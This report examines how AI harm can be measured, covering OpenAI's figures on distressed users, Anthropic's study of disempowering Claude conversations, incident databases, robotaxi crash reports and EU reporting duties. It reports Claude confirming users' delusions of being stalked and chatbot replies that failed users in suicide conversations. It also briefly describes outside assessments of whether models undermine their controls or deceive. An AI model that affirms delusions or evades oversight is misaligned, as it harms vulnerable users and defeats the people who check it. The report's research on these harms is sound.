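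Hospitals could help count cases of self-harm involving chatbots only if staff routinely asked patients about chatbot use. Even lists from courts and complaint bodies would miss almost everyone unfairly refused a loan, so someone would have to examine the lender's own decisions.

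## Can AI companies measure harm from records of use?

AI companies can measure how often users' conversations show signs of a problem, but not how many people came to harm. Because the companies hold the conversations, they don't have to rely on journalists to report cases or victims to remember them. But the signs are so rare that a tiny error in detecting them can double the estimate, and any injury usually happens after the chat ends.

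### From a definition to a percentage

A company first defines the problem, for example as a user describing a plan to end their life. It draws a random sample of conversations and runs a classifier over them, which is software that sorts items into categories and today is often a language model with written instructions. People label some of the same conversations by hand to measure the classifier's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of other conversations it correctly leaves unflagged). The company corrects the flagged share for the classifier's errors and multiplies it by the total number of conversations or users.

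Social media companies have long measured rule-breaking posts in much the same way, and they call the result prevalence. Facebook takes a sample of content views and has reviewers label what people saw. For the third quarter of 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. Because Facebook samples views instead of posts, each post counts in proportion to how often people saw it. Unlike a count of removed posts, prevalence doesn't rise when moderators work harder.

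Chatbot conversations are harder to label than posts, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on the user's state of mind. They are also private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built by Anthropic in which language models read the conversations and summarise patterns across millions of them, so human reviewers don't need to see the raw text. Someone still has to read some conversations to find out how often the models are wrong, and users who give permission for that may not be typical.

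### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

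With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Someone who mentions a suicide plan once in a week of cooking questions counts fully towards the share of users but hardly at all towards the share of messages.

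To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside experts review its definitions, and searched ordinary ChatGPT use for matching conversations. It did not publish the sample size or its classifiers' error rates. It called the work an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed. In a footnote, it compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI tolerates some false positives because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases.

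OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT's replies in conversations about suicide fell short of the company's own standards 65% less often than in mid-August. But it gave no starting rate for ordinary use, so the failure rate could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one relevant reply a week, that would leave 84,000 or 8,400 bad replies a week. The updated model's 91% pass rate on OpenAI's suicide tests doesn't show which figure is closer, because those tests were deliberately difficult. The standard itself is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

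When Mengesha and colleagues published their national self-harm estimate in mid-2026, they still based it on OpenAI's October 2025 share, which suggests that OpenAI had not released a newer one.

### How false positives change the 0.15%

The earlier formula for false answers in surveys also applies to classifiers. Collecting the terms that contain the true share turns it into:

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

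Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies this correction to 0.15% of 800 million users, assuming the classifier catches 80% of true cases. The error rates are invented because OpenAI's are unknown. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI had already corrected the 0.15% figure.

| Specificity | True share | People per week | Flagged users who are true cases |
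|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | None |
| 99.90% | 0.06% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 1 million | 67% |
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million | All |

Raising the classifier's specificity from 99.90% to 99.95% doubles the estimated true share. Sensitivity matters much less. At a specificity of 99.95%, the estimate would be 0.17% instead of 0.13% if the classifier caught only 60% of true cases.

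Errors accumulate when a company counts users instead of conversations, so a specificity of 99.90% is harder to beat than it may sound. OpenAI's figure includes anyone with at least one matching conversation during the week. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 10,000, and a typical user has ten conversations a week. That user then has about a one in 1,000 chance of a false flag, so a specificity of 99.99% per conversation becomes 99.90% per user. If people used ChatGPT twice as often, the number of falsely flagged users would roughly double, and distress would seem to rise even if nobody felt worse.

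Measuring specificity directly takes an enormous amount of reading. Among 10,000 ordinary conversations, a classifier with a specificity of 99.95% would wrongly flag about five, and one with 99.90% about ten. Chance could easily produce either number from either classifier. It is much cheaper to check the flagged cases, because the correction can also take this form:

true share = observed share × share of flags that are correct / sensitivity

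If reviewers checked 1,000 flagged users and found that 667 were true cases, the true share would be 0.15% × 0.667 / 0.8, or about 0.125%. Sampling error from checking only 1,000 users would put the result between about 0.12% and 0.13%. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the missed cases are scattered among hundreds of millions of unflagged users. Reviewers can look at conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, but they will still miss people who hint at a plan in words it doesn't detect.

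### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic has published more detail about its method. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team, which included researchers from outside Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

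A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user had malicious intentions. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Since a chat rarely reveals what a user truly values, the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For beliefs, a severe rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. In some of these conversations, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" to users who thought relatives or intelligence services were stalking them.

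Claude showed severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, but the rate for each was still above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

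The team also looked for signs that the disempowerment had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these two rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. This is plausible, but false positives could outnumber the missing cases. The 95% interval for the 0.048%, from 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for random sampling error. In the team's checks, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure a moderate conversation rated as severe would count as agreement. If the model wrongly rated 0.05% of all conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the 0.076%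 would be false positives. The first screening lowered the rates, because it missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

The team estimated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that its users and replies resemble Claude's. A chatbot used less for software and more for personal advice might well have a higher rate. The result also can't be compared with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted distressed users and Anthropic counted risky conversations. If everyone had ten conversations a week, the same problem could appear in 0.076% of conversations and involve up to 0.76% of users, or far fewer if the same people had many of those conversations.

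To measure the trend, Sharma and colleagues used a different set of conversations, on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the team does not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. A change in the mix of subjects could also raise the overall rate. If relationship conversations grew from 5% to 10% of the total and the share about software fell by the same five points, the rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points even if Claude answered every question as before. Comparing rates within each subject would remove that effect.

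Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would tend to miss them.

Outsiders can do similar research with chat histories that users donate. The study of AI-assisted survey answers, for example, matched 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories to their survey submissions. A group that size is too small to measure rare kinds of distress. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, fewer than one of the 408 on average would show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week, and people in distress may be the least willing to share their chats. But donated histories can cover months of use, and researchers can ask the donors what happened afterwards.

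### What happens outside the chat

Suppose a user describes a plan to kill themselves and never writes again. They may have died, called a friend or switched to another chatbot, and the company's records would look the same in each case. To find out, the company would have to link its accounts to hospital or death records.

The records also don't show whether the chatbot made anyone more distressed, since some users would be distressed anyway. A company, unlike outsiders, could give a new version to a random half of its users and compare the two groups' later conversations. This would show whether the new version leaves people more distressed than the old one, but not whether either is worse than having no chatbot.

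Harm that builds slowly is also easy to miss. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to studying single conversations, so a delusion that grew over several months might look mild in each one.

People who never used the chatbot appear in its records only if someone else mentions them. In the Claude study, the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs was what another person was thinking or feeling. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his wife is a narcissist and he leaves her, she is harmed too, but she has no account for the company to check. The study also left out users with malicious intentions, so it missed anyone they may have defrauded or harassed.

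Developers have no records of many uses of downloadable models, because people can run these models on their own computers. Someone who wants fake nude images or scam messages has a good reason to do so, since a company that hosts a model can refuse the request or close the account. If stricter safeguards push some of these people to downloadable models, the harm rate in the company's records would fall, but the number of victims could stay the same.

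### The company's interest in the result

No outsider has as much access to records of use as the companies do, but the companies decide what counts as harm, where to set the classifier's threshold and whether to publish the result. OpenAI released its figures in an announcement that ChatGPT had improved, at a time when a family was alleging that the chatbot had guided their teenage son to suicide. OpenAI counted only explicit signs of suicide planning, which is a reasonable definition, but counting every hint would also have been reasonable and would have given a higher figure.

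The published results are not especially flattering, though. OpenAI's percentages led to headlines about a million distressed users, and Anthropic's researchers reported a worsening trend that they could not explain. The larger worry is the results companies don't publish, because without them outsiders can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

OpenAI has also said that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. If it published 0.10% next year, the fall could come from a new definition. OpenAI could show whether it did by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and publishing both results.

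Mengesha and colleagues place platform transparency reports in their highest tier of evidence, alongside vehicle crash filings. OpenAI's figures don't yet belong there, because people outside the company can't check a flagged conversation the way they can investigate a crash. EU rules won't necessarily help. Mengesha and colleagues say the rules require providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to monitor them after release, but don't specify how to analyse the data.

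### What outside assessors may see and publish

Both companies began giving outside assessors access in late 2026, mainly to examine the models rather than harm to users. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

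Information that can be redacted includes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. It plans to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which could in principle include checking harm rates. A harm rate given as a percentage of conversations wouldn't identify any customer, but Anthropic would decide whether it counted as customer data.

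METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines a different question, how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also declined to give an unredacted copy to a committee of the UK House of Commons. In a letter dated 4 December, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked to see one in confidence by 11 December.

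OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out the public's conversations with ChatGPT. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models.

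Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. One of their questions is whether this happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models. The answer might show how often models misbehave inside the company, but not how often they harm the public. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

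Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September.

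In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' narrow scope and lack of access to staff messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

To check the 0.15% figure, assessors would need a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations with names removed, but not source code or unreleased models. They could publish how often the classifier was right without revealing trade secrets or quoting users. Privacy is the more serious obstacle, because people who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may not want strangers to read their conversations. OpenAI could ask for their permission, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused, as with donated chat histories.

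## When does a rising count mean a rising risk?

A rising count of AI incidents means AI has become more dangerous to use only if the count has grown faster than use and better reporting doesn't explain the difference. The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) has probably grown more slowly than AI use. That doesn't prove AI is getting safer, because the share of harms that reach the database may have fallen.

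### The stable-bias assumption

A rising count reliably shows rising harm if the source misses the same share of harms in each period, but few sources on AI harm do. Many people make this stable-bias assumption when they trust trends from incident databases, even though they accept that the databases miss most harms. If a database catches 2% of harms in each of two years and its count doubles, harms have doubled too. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for their own method of tracking AI harm, saying that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods measured in the same way.

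The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, about 1.55 times as many. If AI use grew by a factor of 2.8, as ChatGPT's weekly users did between January and December 2025, reports per use would have fallen by about 45%. Under the stable-bias assumption, the harm rate would have fallen by the same amount, but it wouldn't have changed if the reporting probability fell by 45%.

| Reporting probability | Total harms | Harms per use |
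|---|---|---|
| Doubled | × 0.8 | × 0.3 |
| Stayed the same | × 1.6 | × 0.55 |
| Fell by 45% | × 2.8 | No change |
| Fell by 75% | × 6.2 | × 2.2 |

The counts of 233 and 362 incidents are consistent with every row of the table. The figure of 2.8 is also rough. Comparing ChatGPT's average users in each year would give about 2.6, and chatbot users are the wrong measure of exposure for robotaxis or facial recognition.

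The number of recorded incidents can rise while the actual number falls, even if the reporting probability for each type of harm never changes. In an invented example, a database records 1% of deepfake scams and 0.01% of unfair loan refusals. In the first year there are 1,000 scams and 100,000 refusals, and the database records ten of each. In the second year there are 2,000 scams and 80,000 refusals, and it records 20 scams and eight refusals. Recorded incidents have risen by 40%, while actual incidents have fallen by about 19%.

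The mix of AIID incidents has changed. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving interactions with chatbots rose. Incidents of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. People often know when they have lost something to a scam, but often don't know when they have been discriminated against.

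Researchers still treat the total as a measure of risk. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the rise from 233 to 362 under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm" and take rising counts as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. But the count grew at a steady rate, 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Williams and Scurrell also call the counts severe underestimates, which is probably true but concerns the level and not the trend. If use grew faster than incidents, safety work could be catching up despite the rising counts.

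Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years. These late entries probably don't distort the growth in Stanford HAI's counts much. Stanford HAI gave 233 incidents for 2024 in both its 2025 and 2026 reports, so it probably took each year's count soon after the year ended, when similar shares of incidents were still missing. In a copy of the database downloaded today, 2024 has had a year longer than 2025 to collect late entries, which makes the growth between them look smaller.

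### Media interest and fatigue

News coverage can raise or lower the reporting probability. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. With more scrutiny, a larger share of harms gets reported, so the count grows faster than harm does. Atherton also warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". If journalists lose interest in deepfake scams as they become common, the count will grow more slowly than harm or even fall.

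Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe both effects in the AIID in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. They suspect that growing underreporting "heavily dominates", but they don't measure either effect. Their guess is plausible for familiar harms. If harms triple and the AIID's volunteers have no more time than before, they will add a smaller share of cases to the database, even if newspapers cover every one. For a new kind of harm, such as delusions linked to chatbots, growing media interest probably has the larger effect at first. The AIID's total combines both kinds of harm, so nobody can say with confidence which way its bias is moving.

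### Two trends and four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid these problems by estimating harm and exposure separately, using the best sources for each. An analyst first writes a "monitoring question" that names the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. It takes the form "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [events] per [period]?" This stops the analyst from counting suicides in one year and bad chatbot replies in the next.

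The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and exposure (E) in two periods and calculates two trends:

exposure trend = ln(E₂ / E₁)

harm-rate trend = ln(H₂ / H₁) − ln(E₂ / E₁)

A positive number means a rise and a negative one a fall. The two signs together give one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

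The labels don't describe the scale of harm, so total harm can still grow under a "mitigating" trajectory if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls.

Because all four estimates are uncertain, the analyst also gives each one an uncertainty factor, u. An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 has a 95% chance of lying between 2 million and 8 million. The method treats each quantity as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve:

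quantity = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. A computer draws all four quantities many times and sorts each set of draws into a trajectory. If either trend is within about 5% of zero, the set counts as "unclassifiable". The method then moves more weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. If the harm rate rose in half the draws and fell in the other half, all the weight would go to "unclassifiable".

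Mengesha and colleagues provide no formal way to choose u, so the final percentages depend on the analyst's judgment of how wrong each estimate might be, even if the percentages look precise.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to their estimates of undesired chatbot replies about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
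|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with undesired replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with undesired replies | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating". With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method put 58.6% of the weight on "mitigating", 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". If we put the rounded figures into the team's formulas, the rate falls by more than 5% in about 82% of draws and rises by more than 5% in about 14%. The penalty for disagreement lowers the weight on "mitigating" to 58.6%, so that weight isn't the probability that the rate fell.

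Errors in harm and exposure are not independent in this example, although the simulation assumes they are. Both estimates start from OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, and harm is exposure multiplied by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests. Dividing harm by exposure therefore cancels out the 0.15%. If the true figure were 0.3% in both years, harm and exposure would both double and the rate would stay the same. The number of users affects the rate only by giving more weight to months with more users.

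The fall from 60% to 33% therefore only reflects OpenAI's finding that its newer models did better on its tests. If those tests reflect ordinary conversations, the fall is nearly certain and 58.6% is too low. If they don't, the simulation can't show the mismatch, because it uses no other evidence about replies.

The result is less sensitive to the assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If they handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still failed 60% of the time, the overall rate would be about 42%, with 5.1 million bad conversations instead of 4 million. Even if all their conversations had gone badly, it would be about 56%, slightly below the 60% for 2024.

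Yearly totals also hide a drop in harm during 2025. By the team's figures, US users had about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024. The number grew with use to roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, then dropped as OpenAI introduced better models. By December 2025 it was about 29,000, although seven times as many people were using chatbots as in January 2024. The team is right that the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024, but they acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

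Incident records provide a weak check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's tests. Individual cases tripled in both the AIID and the OECD's monitor, as did the relevant conversations, so recorded cases per conversation didn't fall. But these are cases of self-harm or suicidal thoughts rather than bad replies, and there are too few to rule out a fall in the true rate. If the rate had fallen to 0.55 of its earlier level, we would expect five of the AIID's eight cases to come from 2025, which is close to the actual six.

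### Driverless cars

Driverless cars should be an easier case, because US companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injury. They estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

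The mileage is less certain. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far they drive, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash counts alone mix a system's behaviour with the scale of its deployment. For 2025, the team started from the roughly 170 million miles that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had driven in total by December. They scaled this up to the whole industry using two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The crash share is a poor guide to mileage because using it assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors. The 49% estimate alone would give about 233 million miles in 2025 and 4.4 crashes per million, while the 68% estimate alone would give about 136 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. Both rates are below 9.4, so the mileage estimate probably doesn't explain the fall.

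A change in the reporting rules might explain much of it. Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report even minor crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then ended that requirement for most crashes with expected damage of $1,000 or less. Companies must still report such a crash if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something. They must also report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leads to a tow.

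NHTSA wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. Both changes would lower the count even if the cars drove as before.

The 2025 total therefore combines about five and a half months under the old rules with six and a half under the new ones. Mengesha and colleagues mention duplicate and incomplete reports, but not the new threshold, and they gave the crash counts an uncertainty factor of only 1.1, or roughly 10% either way. If half of the 1,021 crashes came after the change, and the new rules excluded a fifth of the crashes that the old ones would have captured, the 2025 total under the old rules would have been about 1,150, or 6.1 per million miles. If the new rules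 excluded half, the total would have been about 1,530, or 8.2 per million miles, and the crash rate would have fallen by 13% since 2024 instead of 42%.

We can't tell from the published figures which is closer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, almost all under the new rules, over an estimated 116 million miles. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles, but it covers one company in four cities, so it can't be compared directly with the whole industry's 9.4 in 2024. The mileage estimate also looks low, because Waymo drove 100 million miles between July 2025 and February 2026 alone, though some of those may have been in other cities.

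In the same data, Waymo had about 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco and 7.2 in Los Angeles. A company could therefore lower its national crash rate by expanding in Phoenix, without making its cars safer in any city.

NHTSA publishes the reports it collects under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* in separate files for before and after 16 June 2025, so anyone comparing years across that date has to combine them. NHTSA also now uses a different data field to identify crashes involving a driverless system, and Waymo (2025) had to adapt its own safety data to the new rules. A fairer comparison would apply the new criteria to the old reports, or count only serious crashes, which companies had to report under both versions of the order.

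NHTSA has no plans to solve this problem for researchers. It describes the reports as an early warning of defects and says they aren't meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. But it still requires companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of the driving system being in use, partly because, it says, changing this limit might make trends harder to compare.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

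A stable bias cancels out when we compare a source with itself, but not when we compare driverless cars with human drivers, because the two groups report crashes differently. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a summary by the US road safety institute IIHS, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. People generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't do so even then. Driverless car companies, by contrast, had to log minor scrapes until the 2025 change.

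One solution is to scale up the human crash rates to account for unreported crashes. If half of all crashes go unreported, the true rate is twice the police-reported one. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, the true injury crash rate is 1.5 times the reported one. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), a study of Waymo's first 7.14 million miles without a driver, corrected its human figures for underreporting and unequal reporting thresholds.

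The correction can reverse the result. In an invented example, driverless cars have five crashes per million miles and police records show four for human drivers.

| Human crashes that go unreported | Estimated human crashes per million miles | Driverless cars compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25% more crashes |
| 40% | 6.7 | 25% fewer |
| 50% | 8 | 38% fewer |
| 60% | 10 | 50% fewer |

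Another solution is to leave out of the count driverless crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) classifies each crash by whether "a reasonable person involved in this crash" would have reported it to the police. This avoids relying on a national estimate of unreported crashes, but it depends on a judgment about each crash and on the company's own description of what happened. Both corrections matter less for severe crashes, because people report a larger share of them.

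Driverless crashes can rise while roads get safer, if driverless cars crash less often than the human drivers they replace. In the example above, suppose half of human crashes go unreported and driverless cars replace 100 million miles of human driving. Driverless crashes would rise by 500, while total crashes would fall by 300. Outsiders can at least attempt this calculation for Waymo, which publishes its mileage (271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026), but few chatbot companies publish anything comparable.

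### Harms that the method couldn't classify

Three of the cases that Mengesha and colleagues tried ended as "unclassifiable".

For cyberattacks on large financial firms, they used annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the year to October 2025. Over the same period, breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of these were at firms of unknown size, and the organisations that supply Verizon's data change every year, so even the direction of the trend for large firms is unclear. Exposure was even harder to estimate, because nobody records all the attacks that fail. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so they assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use it. If that is right, the question is now about cyberattacks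 in general.

The trend in wrongful arrests based on facial recognition depends heavily on how an analyst counts them. The AIID had six matching records for 2022 and six for 2024, and a list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union has two cases in each of those years. But a language model estimated that the AIID's 2022 records covered six arrests and its 2024 records covered between 15 and 71, which would be a 2.5-fold to nearly 12-fold increase.

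To measure exposure, the team estimated the share of US jurisdictions whose police use facial recognition. In the last survey, from 2020, police in 54 of 268 cities used it, and extending the trend to 2025 gave estimates from 25% to 56%. This share also wouldn't reflect an increase in searches by police who already had the software. Police searches on one commercial service reportedly doubled in a year.

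The team had more data on deepfake investment scams, but still not enough to calculate a usable harm rate. For that, it needed to know how many people scammers had approached with deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. Security companies report fourfold to fourteenfold increases in various kinds of deepfake attack, but over different periods and mostly outside investment fraud. The team thinks exposure probably grew faster than harm, which would make the trajectory "mitigating", but it considered the evidence too weak to classify it that way.

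Dividing instead by the number of US adults online, which is easy to find, would have been misleading. That number has barely changed since 2023, so any rise in victims would look like a rise in the harm rate, even if scammers had simply sent ten times as many messages. In the scam and cyberattack cases, only criminals know how many attempts took place. Abstaining was right in all three cases, although it leaves the method without a result for some of the harms that worry people most.

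### An incident index for insurers

Trout and colleagues asked a broader question: whether incidents involving the most advanced AI models had grown more slowly than use. The lead author works at a company that insures AI agents, and the co-authors include staff of insurers, universities and AI developers. They wanted a figure like road deaths per mile driven. None exists for AI, so they built one index of incidents and another of use, both starting at 1 in 2023.

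The incident index averages four series:

- AIID incidents involving generative or advanced AI
- OpenAI's moderation actions, the complaints it received under EU rules, and its reports to a US child protection centre
- accounts that Anthropic banned, and its reports to the same centre
- lawsuits involving such AI

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts twice.

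By 2025 the incident index had reached about 3.8 and the usage index about 19, so incidents per use had fallen by about 80%. The ratio still fell by at least 69% when the team left out any single series, and it fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two. It rose sharply in the remaining version, which left out both the AIID and the lawsuits. The team attributes that rise partly to missing company data for 2023.

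These tests show that no single series produces the result, but they can't show that the series measure harm or that their biases are stable. If people reported a shrinking share of harms to every source, leaving one out would make little difference to the result. The true harm rate could have stayed level only if the chance that a harm entered the index fell by about 80% over two years. That is a large fall, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AIID is growing.

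The incident index also combines very different events, including account bans and lawsuits. A company that invests in detection will ban more accounts, so the index can rise because a company prevented harm. The lawsuits include copyright claims, which have little to do with whether a chatbot is reliable. The team acknowledges most of these problems, calling the index a very noisy signal and saying that three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistical trend.

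Part of the 80% fall comes from the choice of denominator. Business spending on models grew 25-fold from 2023 to 2025, while AIID incidents roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Harmful use could have fallen further if detection improved. Still, the gap between 12% in one year and 80% in two is a good reason not to treat the 80% as a measured improvement in safety.

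Even a correct incident rate does not measure severity. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident rose tenfold, an insurer's expected loss per use would double.

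## What measurement would track AI risk reliably?

A reliable measure of AI harm would combine a large repeated survey, case reviews, audited company logs and published usage figures. Compulsory incident reports can't replace these, because current laws cover few harms and even a complete set of reports would give a count rather than a rate. Any such system would be little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

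### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73, which Wei and Heim list among the few incident-reporting mandates for AI, requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. High-risk systems include software that scores loan applicants. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second duty, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

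Article 73 will cover cases where a biased scoring model unlawfully refuses a shopkeeper a loan, but the supplier can only report refusals that it knows were discriminatory. A legal duty to report makes companies more likely to disclose the harms they find, but does little to help anyone detect harms in the first place.

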